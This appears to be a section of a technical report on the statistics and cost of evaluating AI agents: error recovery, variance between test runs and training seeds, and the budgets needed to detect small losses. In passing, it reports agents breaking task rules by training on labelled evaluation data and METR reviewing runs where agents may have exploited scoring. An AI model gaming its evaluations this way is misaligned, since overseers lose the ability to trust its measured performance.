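The ruinous error rate h is roughly the rate at which an agent makes serious mistakes, multiplied by the share of them it never repairs. If an agent makes serious mistakes at 2% of steps and repairs half of them, h is 1%. If the share repaired falls from 50% to 40%, h rises by a fifth, but if it falls from 90% to 80%, h doubles. A restriction could therefore halve an agent's horizon by making it slightly worse at noticing its mistakes, even if the agent makes no more mistakes than before.

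Agents' ability to recover from errors varies widely. *When to Intervene?* (2026) reports that agents repaired, without help, 54.8% of 1,202 errors on OSWorld's computer-use tasks and 32.8% of 201 errors on web tasks. Half of the recoveries took at most two or three steps, but the longest took 78. Three models that attempted the same tasks repaired 44%, 64% and 53% of their errors, so the ability can also differ between models.

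Other studies found less recovery. In *ReflectPO* (2026), a small model, Qwen3-8B, corrected 19% of its erroneous steps, and it corrected every error in only 14% of the trajectories that contained any. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* counted only mistakes that led the agent off any path to a solution. Agents still completed the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained such a mistake. Software agents often recovered because test results and error messages exposed the mistake, while computer-use agents more often noticed it but stayed stuck.

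That study also found that a step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the previous step had been wrong. Part of this could reflect difficult tasks, where agents make many mistakes regardless of earlier ones. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* gives the same warning about observational evidence in general, because errors are not randomly assigned to trajectories. Sinha and colleagues avoided the problem by inserting the errors themselves.

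*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* models recovery with three states: clean, contaminated and failed. At each step, a clean trajectory becomes contaminated with probability q, and a contaminated one returns to the clean state with probability r or fails permanently with probability b. The paper plots the model with q at 3% and b at 5%. Suppose that r is 20% for the unrestricted agent and 10% for the restricted one, and that an attempt passes only if it ends in the clean state. The restricted agent then eventually repairs 67% of its errors, compared with 80% for the unrestricted agent.

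| Task length (steps) | Unrestricted agent passes | Restricted agent passes | Trajectories per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86% | 82% | 910 |
| 50 | 69% | 56% | 210 |
| 100 | 53% | 36% | 139 |
| 200 | 30% | 15% | 112 |

Recovery also makes the success rate fall more slowly as tasks get longer. Extrapolating with p^n from the unrestricted agent's 86% success rate on 10-step tasks gives about 5% at 200 steps, but the true rate is 30%. Many failures on short tasks come from errors that the agent would have repaired with a few more steps. Short tasks are therefore a poor way to measure recovery, and detecting this loss takes over six times as many trajectories at 10 steps as at 100.

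### Tasks that differ in difficulty

Mittal also projected how the tested models would perform at the lengths of well-known benchmarks. The paper gives a mean per-step reliability of 61% and projects success rates of 42% for eight steps and 24% for 100. But 0.61^8 is only about 2%, so the projection cannot come from putting the mean into the formula. No other single reliability fits all five projected figures either, as the last column shows:

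| Task length (steps) | Mittal's projection | 0.61^n | Average of three invented groups | Reliability that would give the projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 42% | 2% | 41% | 89.7% |
| 15 | 36% | 0.06% | 36% | 93.4% |
| 20 | 33% | 0.005% | 34% | 94.6% |
| 30 | 30% | under 0.001% | 30% | 96.1% |
| 100 | 24% | under 0.001% | 24% | 98.6% |

Mittal does not explain the calculation, but most likely computed the success rate for each cell separately and then averaged the results. The invented groups in the table show how this could work. A quarter of the cells have a per-step reliability of 99.95%, a quarter have 95% and half have 24%, so the mean is 61%. At eight steps, the weakest half fails almost every time, and nearly all successes come from the other two groups. By 100 steps, only the best group still passes. The average success rate therefore falls much more slowly than p^n predicts,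 and the apparent per-step reliability rises with length, although no cell's reliability changes.

The same effect complicates the debate over whether agents' error rates fall during a task. Ord's half-life model fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own two-parameter curve, with a caveat in a footnote that mixing easy and hard tasks would make the error rate appear to fall with length. Ord abandoned the model in 2026 because Weibull curves fitted to METR's data gave a k below 1 for every agent. The value was around 0.6 for most agents and about 0.37 for the human testers.

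A k below 1 could mean that agents become more reliable as they settle into a task, or only that some tasks are easier than others. Zhao simulated agents with a constant error rate within each task, varied the difficulty between tasks, and got a fitted k of 0.53, which is lower than the typical value for real agents. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* suggests another reading, in which a task's length works like an opponent's rating in chess, and reports that this explains METR's data about as well as a constant error rate does.

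Zhao showed that repeated attempts at the same tasks can help to distinguish an error rate that is constant within each task from one that rises. If the rate is constant, the share of 30-minute tasks that an agent passes on both of two attempts should match its success rate on 60-minute tasks of equal difficulty, because two short attempts carry the same total risk as one long attempt. If the agent passes both short attempts more often than that, its error rate is probably rising within tasks.

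In the first release of METR's data, the five leading models showed this pattern, even when Zhao paired only attempts from different batches to avoid shared technical faults. In the later release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times. Zhao's method also assumes that difficulty has the same distribution at every length, and a rising error rate is hard to distinguish from the effect of human time being a poor measure of some tasks' difficulty. Settling the question would require experiments that test the same task at several lengths. So far, there is only weak evidence that error rates either fall or rise within a task.

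Uneven task difficulty makes a loss harder to detect even if the error rate within each task is constant. Suppose that pooled results follow the Weibull curve with a k of 0.6 only because the tasks differ in difficulty, and a restriction doubles the error rate on all of them. Doubling the error rate has the same effect as doubling every task's length. At the 50% horizon, success drops from 50% to 35%, whereas with equally difficult tasks it would drop to 25%. Detecting the drop takes 166 trajectories per agent instead of 55, because the agents fail many of the hardest tasks and pass many of the easiest ones with or without the restriction. The conversion ln(S2)/ln(S1) also underestimates the error ratio, giving 1.5 when the true ratio is 2.

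The kind of work matters as well as its length. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, gave 10 open models 396 tasks in three domains, sorted into four bands by the time a human would need, and recorded 23,392 attempts. These are the average scores, with partial credit for completed subtasks:

| Domain | Up to 5 minutes | 5–30 minutes | 30–120 minutes | Over 120 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
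| Software engineering | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Scores halved in software engineering but hardly changed in document processing. The time a task takes a person is a poor guide to the number of steps an agent takes. A 45-to-60-minute document task may need only four to eight tool calls, while a software task of the same duration needs 15 to 25. Across all domains, the models fully completed 76.3% of the shortest tasks and 59.8%, 50.5% and 52.1% of tasks in the three successively longer bands. A constant error rate on equally difficult tasks could not produce the rise from 50.5% to 52.1%.

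Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster than p^n predicts because one error leads to another, though their evidence is weak. For Qwen3 30B, they raise the 75.8% success rate on the shortest tasks to the fourth power, which gives 33%, and compare that with the model's 22% on 30-to-120-minute tasks. But even the shortest of these longer tasks takes a human six times as long as the longest task in the first group. Raising 75.8% to the sixth power gives 19%, which is lower than the model's actual rate. Their test software also stopped attempts that reached a step limit or used too much text, which affects long tasks most.

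They also report that GLM-4.5 Air failed to complete even the first subtask in 1% of attempts in the shortest band and 25% in the longest. They read this as a sign of linked errors. The increase fits uneven difficulty at least as well, since an agent that fails at the first subtask has had little time for errors to accumulate.

These differences make the choice of tasks as important as their number. If a restriction harms only software work, and a test gives equal weight to software and two other domains, the overall score drops by a third as much as the software score. Detecting the harm from the overall score therefore takes about nine times as many trajectories as detecting it from software tasks alone.

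## How much do results vary between test runs and between training runs?

An agent that attempts the same 500 tasks twice usually gets scores one or two percentage points apart. Two models trained with the same recipe but different random seeds also differ slightly in true ability. More testing averages out the variation between test runs but not the variation between training runs. If a developer trains one model per recipe and training runs vary by a typical amount, even unlimited testing cannot reliably detect a gap between recipes of less than about four points.

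### One agent, ten test runs

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, a paper from KTH in Stockholm, tested three open models on the 500 software bugs in SWE-bench Verified. Each model ran with two *scaffolds*, the programs that connect a model to its tools, and at two *temperatures*, which set how randomly the model picks each token (a word or part of a word). At temperature 0, the model should always pick the most likely token. The researchers ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, producing 60,000 trajectories. The table shows the average share of bugs fixed and the standard deviation, the typical distance between one run's score and that average.

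| Model and scaffold | Usual temperature: bugs fixed | Standard deviation (points) | Temperature 0: bugs fixed | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% | 0.7 | 16.4% | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% | 1.4 | 22.3% | 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% | 1.0 | 20.4% | 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 1.5 | 19.2% | 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% | 1.1 | 63.8% | 1.6 |
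| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% | 1.5 | 35.4% | 1.7 |

The best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. In R2E-Gym at its usual temperature, Qwen3-32B fixed 21.4% of the bugs in its worst run and 26.4% in its best. A developer who compared two single runs could therefore have reported an improvement of several points without having changed the agent.

The runs still differed at temperature 0. Tiny rounding errors in a model's arithmetic depend on the hardware and on how the server groups requests. They can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely, and the model then continues from a different text. Pairs of runs typically diverged within the first 1% of the trajectory. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median point of divergence was the fifth token at the usual temperature and the 56th at temperature 0.

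In one example, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 wrote the same 93 tokens about a missing feature in Django, a web framework. One then continued "Let me search for the Paginator class", and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file and inserted its new code in the wrong place. The second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

The paper reports that the standard deviation never fell at temperature 0 and sometimes rose. However, with ten runs per combination, one standard deviation has to be about twice another for the difference to be significant, so even the largest rise, from 0.7 to 1.2, is not significant. Temperature 0 had a much clearer effect on ability, lowering DeepSWE-preview's bug-fixing score in nano-agent by 11 points. A tester who chooses temperature 0 for repeatability still gets noisy scores and may also weaken the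 agent.

The paper recommends 36 runs per agent to detect a one-point difference, assuming the median standard deviation of 1.5 points. Eight runs are enough at the lowest standard deviation in the table, 0.7 points, but the highest requires 51. On this benchmark, 36 runs amount to 18,000 trajectories per agent.

### Do longer trajectories make scores noisier?

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* also argues that longer trajectories amplify variance because early differences have more steps to grow, but it leaves tests on longer tasks to future work. The argument is plausible for the agent's text and actions, since two long attempts at the same task may end up with little in common. But a pass/fail score records only whether each attempt succeeded, which limits how much the score can vary.

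A single pass/fail result has a variance of at most 0.25. If the results on 500 tasks are independent, the variance of their average is at most 0.25 / 500, or 0.0005. The run-to-run standard deviation is the square root of this variance, so it cannot exceed 2.24 percentage points, however much the trajectories vary. The highest value in the table is 1.8 points, about 80% of that limit.

Task length affects the noise only through the success rate. Longer tasks make scores noisier up to the agent's 50% horizon and steadier beyond it. Suppose an agent with 99% per-step reliability attempts 500 equally difficult tasks, and its error rate is constant, as the formula p^n assumes. The standard deviation of its score is 1.3 points for 10-step tasks, 2.2 points at its 50% horizon of 69 steps, 1.5 points for 200-step tasks, and 0.4 points for 500-step tasks, which it almost always fails.

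The limit assumes independent results. If the provider of a hosted model changes its software during a run, or an outage spoils an hour of testing, many tasks go wrong together and the score can vary more. Long tasks are expensive, so their benchmarks tend to be small. With 50 tasks instead of 500, the limit on the standard deviation rises to 7.1 points.

### Variation within tasks and between tasks

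Most of the standard deviations in the table are well below the limit because some bugs are much harder than others. A bug that an agent always fixes or never fixes adds no variation between runs. DeepSWE-preview fixed 34.4% of the bugs in R2E-Gym on an average attempt, and it fixed 15.5% of them in all five attempts. If all the bugs had been equally difficult, it would have fixed only 0.5% of them in all five.

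Multiplying the squared standard deviation by the number of tasks gives the *within-task variance*, the average variance of repeated attempts at one task. For DeepSWE-preview this is 0.015² × 500, or about 0.11, half of the total variance of 0.226. The other half comes from differences in difficulty between tasks. For Devstral-2 in nano-agent, the within-task variance is 0.06, about a quarter of the total.

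Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, proposed that evaluators report this split as an *intraclass correlation*, a measure that medical researchers use to check whether repeated measurements agree:

intraclass correlation = between-task variance / (between-task variance + within-task variance)

An intraclass correlation near 1 means that an agent nearly always passes or nearly always fails any given task. The estimates above correspond to about 0.5 for DeepSWE-preview and 0.74 for Devstral-2. Mustahsan and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-5 answer GAIA's questions with web search, 64 times each. On the 26 hardest questions, GPT-4o's accuracy was 6.6% and its intraclass correlation was 0.304, compared with 44.2% and 0.629 for GPT-5. They conclude that GPT-5 is more consistent as well as more capable, and advise trusting a gain in accuracy only if the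 intraclass correlation also rises.

That advice does not suit a tester planning a sample size, because power depends on the amount of within-task variance, and the intraclass correlation is only a share of the total variance. GPT-4o fails nearly all of these questions, so its total variance is only 0.062, of which 0.043 is within tasks. GPT-5's total is 0.247, of which 0.092 is within tasks. A single run on the 26 questions therefore has a standard deviation of about 4.1 points for GPT-4o and 5.9 points for GPT-5, even though GPT-5's higher intraclass correlation makes it look steadier.

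The split also explains why the 18,000 trajectories above are fewer than the two-proportion formula requires. For agents that pass about 34% of tasks, the formula gives roughly 35,000 per agent for a one-point difference, because it assumes that each agent attempts its own random sample of tasks. When both agents attempt the same 500 bugs, differences in task difficulty cancel and only the within-task variance remains. But the result then applies only to those 500 bugs, not to software bugs in general.

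### Adding training runs to the calculation

A developer who wants to know what a training restriction does in general has a harder problem than comparing two finished agents. Suppose the developer trains K models with the restriction and K without it, and has every model attempt the same T tasks m times each. The developer averages the scores for each recipe and subtracts one average from the other. The variance of that difference is

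2 × (training-run variance) / K + (variance of task-specific differences) / T + 2 × (within-task variance) / (K × T × m)

The first term comes from chance differences between training runs. Models trained with the same recipe can have different true success rates, and averaging K models divides the resulting variance by K. The 2 appears because both recipes have this variance. Adding tasks or attempts does not make the term smaller.

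The middle term reflects how much the restriction's effect varies between tasks. A restriction might lower scores by ten points on one kind of task and not at all on another, and a test that happens to include many tasks of the first kind will exaggerate the average loss. Only adding tasks reduces this term. Differences in difficulty alone don't contribute, because both recipes are tested on the same tasks. The term can be omitted if the developer cares only about the tasks in the test.

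The last term is the noise from individual attempts, averaged over all K × T × m trajectories for each recipe. For the coding agents above, the within-task variance is about 0.06 to 0.11.

The formula assumes that a lucky training run improves a model by the same amount on every task. Chance can also make a model good at some tasks and bad at others, which adds a fourth term that shrinks as K × T grows. With only one model per recipe, a tester cannot separate this variation from uneven effects of the restriction across tasks.

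The next table applies the formula to invented but plausible inputs. The standard deviation between training runs is 1 point, the standard deviation of the restriction's effect across tasks is 10 points, and the within-task variance is 0.1. The last column is the standard error multiplied by 2.80, the factor for 80% power.

| Models per recipe | Tasks | Attempts per task by each model | Trajectories per recipe | Minimum detectable difference (points) |
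|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 1 | 500 | 7.0 |
| 1 | 500 | 4 | 2,000 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 500 | 1 | 2,000 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 500 | 10 | 5,000 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 500 | 1 | 5,000 | 2.5 |
| 1 | unlimited | unlimited | unlimited | 4.0 |

Testing ten models once on each task can detect much smaller losses than testing one model ten times on each task, although the number of trajectories is the same. It can even detect smaller losses than unlimited testing of one model.

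### What unlimited testing cannot detect

The last row of the table shows the smallest difference that can be detected with one model per recipe, even with unlimited testing. Unlimited testing removes the second and third terms of the variance and leaves 2 × (1 point)². The standard error is then √2, or 1.41 points, and the smallest detectable difference is 2.80 times that, or 3.96 points. The tester would know exactly how good the two models are, but not whether the restriction or the random seed made one better than the other.

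The 4,270 trajectories per agent that distinguish 99% from 98.9% per-step reliability on 50-step tasks are enough only for comparing two particular agents. They are not enough to test whether a restriction causes the drop, because the three-point gap in success rate is below the floor. With one model per recipe and a training-run standard deviation of 1 point, power cannot exceed about 56%, however many trajectories are run. A drop from 99% to 98% produces a 24-point gap on the same tasks, which is far above the floor.

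Ignoring training-run variance also causes false alarms. Suppose a developer trains two models with the same recipe, gives each ten attempts at 500 tasks, and calculates the standard error only from the noise between attempts. With the inputs above, the developer will find a significant difference about 42% of the time instead of 5%. The two models do differ, but it would be wrong to attribute the difference to the recipe, which was the same for both.

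Training more models lets the tester detect smaller differences, but the tester usually has to estimate the training-run variance from those same models, which reduces power somewhat. With three models per recipe, unlimited testing and a standard deviation of 1 point between training runs, the minimum detectable difference is 2.3 points if the tester already knows the standard deviation and about 3.1 points if the tester has to estimate it from the six models.

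### How much do training runs vary?

Most of the evidence on language models comes from appendices where researchers report repeating their own training with a few different seeds. The seed determines things like the order of the training data and the starting values of any new weights. In reinforcement learning, where a model practises on tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward, chance also affects which attempts the model learns from.

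*PRIOR* (2026) trained an image-reading model to use tools and repeated the reinforcement learning from two different starting points. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) compared two training methods on mathematics, and *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained models to write programs. *DAGent* (2026) and *SD-Search* (2026) are closer to the agents considered here. *DAGent* trained agents to do multi-step research, and *SD-Search* trained models to answer questions with a search engine.

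| Study | Model size (billions of parameters) | Seeds per recipe | Standard deviation between seeds (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PRIOR* | 7 | 3 | 0.2 and 1.1 |
| *The Illusion of Diversity* | 1.5 and 7 | 3 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | 7 | 3 | 0.7 to 1.0 |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | 32 | 3 | below 0.5 |
| *DAGent* | 8 | 3 | below 1.6 |
| *SD-Search* | 3 | 5 | 0.6 to 1.0 on large test sets, 2.2 to 2.8 on a small one |

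A training-run standard deviation of about 1 point is therefore a reasonable assumption for planning, but some recipes vary much more. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), AI coding agents tried to improve a model with four billion parameters. Most standard deviations across three training seeds were between one and three points, but the largest were 5.6 points on mathematics and 6.9 on code. The formula for the floor turns these figures into the smallest gap that unlimited testing can detect with 80% power, assuming the tester knows the standard deviation:

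| Models per recipe | Training-run standard deviation 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 points | 4.0 | 7.9 | 19.8 |
| 3 | 1.1 points | 2.3 | 4.6 | 11.4 |
| 10 | 0.6 points | 1.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 |

The published figures are less certain than they look because three seeds give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. If three runs give a standard deviation of 1 point, the 95% confidence interval for the true value is about 0.5 to 6.3 points. *CRAX* (2026), a set of benchmarks for reinforcement learning outside language models, ran 20 seeds in each of eight environments. In two of them, the confidence interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three, because the first three results happened to be close together and the next 17 were more spread out.

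The same caution applies to the two standard deviations from *PRIOR*, which were 0.19 points for models that started from a smaller set of examples and 1.08 points for those that started from the full set. The larger is 5.7 times the smaller, but with three seeds each, it would have to be 6.2 times to be significantly different. If the difference is real, a recipe can change how much models vary between training runs as well as their average performance. A restriction might do the same, and the first term of the formula would then add the two recipes' variances instead of doubling one.

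Differences between training seeds also include noise from the test itself. *SD-Search* evaluated the same trained models on every test set, and the standard deviation across seeds was lowest on sets with over 3,000 questions and highest on one with 125. Much of the extra variation on the 125-question set probably comes from its small size. The figures in *The Illusion of Diversity* contain less of this noise because they average 32 attempts at each problem.

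Only a few studies compare the two sources of variation directly. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate written examples, and repeated the same recipe with different seeds while keeping the test fixed. The variance between training runs was about twice the sampling variance that error bars usually show. The researchers had previously assumed that a repeated training run would give the same score, and they admit to "reporting differences finer than our ruler could resolve".

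*OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) compares three nearly identical reinforcement-learning runs of an eight-billion-parameter model for software and command-line tasks. Their average scores varied by about 1.6 points on benchmarks similar to the training tasks and 2.0 points on others. This spread is hard to interpret because one run used a different learning rate and the researchers tested two of the three runs only once, so they could not separate training luck from test noise. They conclude that a gain of 5.4 points on SWE-bench Verified is unlikely to be chance.

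Using the same seeds for both recipes might remove some of the luck from the comparison. *The Illusion of Diversity* used seeds 0, 1 and 2 for both, and the new method beat the old one by 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points with the smaller model and by 2.3, 2.4 and 1.9 points with the larger. The standard deviations of these differences are about 0.2 and 0.3 points, whereas 0.8 and 0.6 would be typical if runs that share a seed were unrelated. Three pairs are too few to be sure, but a shared seed may give both recipes similar luck, for example by presenting the training data in the same order.

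### Separating the two sources in a large experiment

Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, measured both kinds of variation on a much larger scale, but for agents whose weights never changed. They studied *agent evolution*, in which a program repeatedly rewrites an agent's prompts, notes or scaffold and keeps the versions that score higher. They applied seven such methods to six models on four benchmarks. They usually repeated each combination eight times, and they tested every resulting agent eight or 16 times. In total, they completed 1,030 evolution runs and collected over 2.1 million test trajectories.

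Testing one agent repeatedly measures evaluation noise directly. To estimate how much agents from different training runs of the same method truly differ, Zeng and colleagues calculated the variance of the agents' average scores and subtracted the part expected from evaluation noise alone. The standard deviation ranged from 1.0 to 4.5 points for evaluation noise and from 0 to 12.3 points for true differences between training runs.

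They then asked how many runs a fair comparison of two methods would take. In nine earlier papers on agent evolution, the new method beat its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points, and a quarter of the margins were smaller than 1.2 points. The table shows how many runs each method needs for 80% power. The first two columns of results are for one evaluation per agent, and the last is for so many evaluations that evaluation noise disappears.

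| Benchmark | Test tasks | 3.4-point gap | 1.2-point gap | 3.4-point gap, no evaluation noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | 281 | 5 | 33 | 1 |
| OfficeQA | 148 | 10 | 75 | 5 |
| ALFWorld | 67 | 19 | 152 | 9 |
| Terminal-Bench | 53 | 23 | 181 | 3 |

Smaller benchmarks need more evolution runs. On Terminal-Bench, a tester who ran four of the methods once each would correctly identify the best one only 33% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. Most of the noise on Terminal-Bench comes from the test, so repeated evaluation cuts the number of evolution runs needed from 23 to three. On OfficeQA and ALFWorld, it cuts the number only by about half, because different evolution runs produce agents of different quality. None of the 171 results in the earlier papers had an error bar, and only six were averaged over more than one evolution run.

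The variation between runs grew as evolution went on. All runs of a method start from the same agent, but each round picks a winner by a noisy score, so the runs diverge. On Terminal-Bench, two methods' own validation scores rose by 6.9 to 9.0 points, but when Zeng and colleagues retested the same agents, the measured change was between +0.4 and −3.2 points. A developer who saves several versions of a model during training and keeps the one with the highest score can overestimate its improvement in the same way.

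Zeng and colleagues varied prompts and scaffolds, not weights, so these figures can't be used to estimate variance between training runs. They also note that reinforcement learning may behave differently. The method of separating the two sources of variance still applies, since the same subtraction works for a set of trained models.

### One task, many runs

Developers who care about a single task cannot average the noise over other tasks. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave coding agents a working program that predicts whether a flight will leave late and asked them to improve it. They scored each resulting program on a million flights that the agents never saw. The score was the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. The starting program scored 0.7148. They ran each of six agent-model pairings 52 times.

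The typical standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107, while the best and worst pairings differed by 0.0095 on average. When the experimenters compared two pairings using three runs of each, the weaker one scored higher between 28% and 44% of the time. They estimate that detecting the differences they observed between agents would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. Retraining a finished program changed its score by only about 0.0002, so nearly all the variation came from what the agents did.

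Switching to a larger model from the same family raised the average score by 0.0091, which is 7.1 standard errors from zero, but when a single run of each model was compared, the smaller one scored higher 28% of the time. The improvement also depended on the agent software. An agent called pi gained 0.0152, significantly more than the other two agents. The seven highest scores were misleading because they all came from the ten runs, out of 312, that broke the task's rules on data, for example by training on the labelled evaluation file.

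Repeating this task, however many times, cannot show which agent is better at other work. T is 1 in the formula, so the variance of task-specific differences is not reduced. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka scored the same programs on flights from the following year, their gain over the starting code was only a third as large.

### Variation between scaffolds

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), a study with more tasks, found a similar amount of noise. It tested 432 configurations five times each and attributed about 54% of the variance in scores to differences between runs of the same configuration. Higher-scoring configurations varied less. The information the agent received about its task affected the results more than the choice of model did.

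A scaffold can affect one model more than another. In the KTH experiment, Devstral-2's bug-fix rate was 32 percentage points higher than DeepSWE-preview's when both used nano-agent at their usual temperatures. With R2E-Gym, the scaffold DeepSWE's developers had used to train it, Devstral-2 led by half a point. Both gaps come from ten runs on 500 tasks, so evaluation noise cannot explain the difference between them.

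*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 30,859 attempts across 22 benchmarks. It used *generalizability theory*, a method from educational testing, to divide the variance in scores between the model, the task and the scaffold. *Reliability* is the share of the variance in observed scores that reflects lasting differences between leaderboard entries. It was between 0.94 and 0.99 for fixed pairs of model and scaffold, and between 0.15 and 0.84 for models regardless of scaffold.

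A leaderboard can have high reliability and still be unable to detect small differences, because it includes systems whose scores vary widely. If the systems' true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, a reliability of 0.94 still allows a typical error of nearly four points in each score. An error of that size leaves most of the systems correctly ranked, but it is too large to tell whether a restriction lowers a score by two points.

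Hardy and colleagues also found a limit like the one from training-run variance. Most of their benchmarks had results from only two or three scaffolds, and even an infinite number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.1. The remaining uncertainty arises because some models suit particular scaffolds better than others do, and only testing in more scaffolds reduces it. A developer who tests a restricted and an unrestricted model in one scaffold learns how much the restriction lowers performance there, but cannot learn from extra tasks whether the loss would be the same in another scaffold.

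## What does a large enough comparison cost?

At the average price in one large published test of agents, distinguishing 99% per-step reliability from 98% costs about $240, and distinguishing it from 98.9% costs about $15,700. On tasks that take an agent hours, the same two comparisons cost about $60,000 and $4 million. These figures exclude the cost of training the models.

### Published prices

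Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. They paid about $40,000 for 21,730 trajectories, or $1.84 each, at the token prices of 24 September 2025.

Individual prices were often far from that average. One pass through a set of data-analysis tasks cost $13 on average, while one pass through Online Mind2Web, a set of 300 website tasks, cost over $450. Claude Opus 4.1 cost 150 times as much per input token as Gemini 2.0 Flash. Scaffolds also affect the price. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, the EvalEval Coalition's cost survey of April 2026, cites an experiment in which costs on identical tasks varied 33-fold across agent configurations.

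The survey also covers PaperBench, in which an agent tries to replicate a machine-learning paper from scratch. One attempt at one paper costs about $400 in model use with o1, a model OpenAI released in December 2024, and about $66 in grading. A full evaluation on all 20 papers costs about $9,500.

Few prices are available for long tasks with 2026 models. In July 2026, METR had six models try to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which human volunteers had already competed for two years. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, each run had a limit of $10,000 for computing and operating costs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real speedups of about 1% and 1.5%, but the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise.

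Token prices fall quickly. Kapoor and colleagues note that o3 became 80% cheaper after its release. But developers also move to longer tasks as their agents improve. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that for tasks agents complete, the cost of using an agent relative to a human does not rise with task length. If so, a task that takes a human ten times as long costs roughly ten times as much to test.

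### A budget for two finished agents

The next table shows four prices per trajectory multiplied by the number of trajectories needed for three comparisons on 50-step tasks. The $32 price is for the most expensive agent on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a set of 50 software bugs. Running an agent once on all 50 bugs cost between $4 and $1,600.

| Price per trajectory | 99% and 98% (64 per agent) | 99% and 98.5% (210 per agent) | 99% and 98.9% (4,270 per agent) |
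|---|---|---|---|
| $1.84 (leaderboard average, September 2025) | $240 | $770 | $15,700 |
| $32 (costliest agent on 50 bugs, April 2026) | $4,100 | $13,400 | $273,000 |
| $466 (PaperBench with o1, survey of April 2026) | $60,000 | $196,000 | $4.0 million |
| $10,000 (METR's spending limit, July 2026) | $1.3 million | $4.2 million | $85 million |

Longer tasks need the same numbers of trajectories if the agents are correspondingly more reliable. The last two rows only illustrate prices, because PaperBench has 20 papers and gives partial credit, and METR's experiment had a single task.

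*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* estimates that running every test on the leaderboard eight times would raise the bill from $40,000 to about $320,000. Eight runs would still miss small losses on the smaller benchmarks. With a within-task variance of 0.1, eight attempts at each of the 50 bugs can detect differences down to about six percentage points between two agents. A drop in per-step reliability from 99% to 98.9% lowers the success rate on 50-step tasks by only three points.

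### Training as a separate line

A developer who wants to know whether the restriction caused a difference also needs several training runs. With the same inputs as before, including a standard deviation of 1 point between training runs, detecting a three-point loss takes about seven models per recipe, each attempting the same 500 tasks once, for a total of 14 training runs and 7,000 trajectories.

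The survey prices an hour on an H100, a processor widely used for training, at $2.50. If training one small model takes 1,000 H100 hours, an invented but plausible figure, each run costs $2,500. The survey puts the cost of training the largest models at $50 million to $100 million, and the table uses the lower figure.

| | Small models, $1.84 per trajectory | Small models, $466 per trajectory | Largest models, $466 per trajectory |
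|---|---|---|---|
| 14 training runs | $35,000 | $35,000 | $700 million |
| 7,000 trajectories | $12,900 | $3.3 million | $3.3 million |
| Total | $48,000 | $3.3 million | $703 million |

For small models, training is the larger expense when tasks are cheap, but testing makes up 99% of the cost when tasks are long. No developer is likely to pay for the comparison in the last column. If the restriction affects only a late stage of training, all 14 models can start from the same partly trained model, so the developer pays 14 times only for that stage.

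Testing during training adds to the cost. The survey's example is Pythia, a family of 16 research models with 154 saved versions each. Running even a standard set of short questions on all 2,464 versions can cost more than the training did.

### Time, environments, grading and retries

Longer attempts cost more because each one needs a computer for its full duration. In MLE-Bench, agents get 24 hours on a GPU for each of 75 data-science competitions. One pass therefore takes 1,800 GPU-hours, which cost $2,700 at the survey's rental price, about half of the $5,500 total. Running the attempts in parallel saves time but does not reduce the rental cost.

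Running attempts in parallel also takes engineering work. Kapoor and colleagues report that a benchmark can take weeks if the attempts run one after another. They cut this to hours with hundreds of virtual machines, but had to write software to manage the machines. Before they built a common system, connecting a single benchmark could take a person-week.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes similar delays. METR runs each task six times, for about 1,000 runs per model. These could in theory finish in about a day, but an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks because equipment fails, some tasks need repair, and people have to review runs in which the agent may have exploited the scoring instead of doing the task.

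Grading can cost more than the attempt itself. PaperBench's grading cost of $66 per paper is for o3-mini, a relatively cheap model, to check an agent's work against a detailed list of criteria. Grading with o1 would cost about $830 per paper, twice as much as the attempt, and would raise the cost of the 64-trajectory comparison from about $60,000 to about $157,000.

Some attempts fail for reasons unrelated to the model. Kapoor and colleagues found that, on three of their benchmarks, agents had met an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of failed tasks. Rerunning such attempts costs more, but keeping them adds failures that make the two agents look more alike. The tester has to set the rule for reruns in advance and apply it to both agents, or the reruns can create a difference between them.

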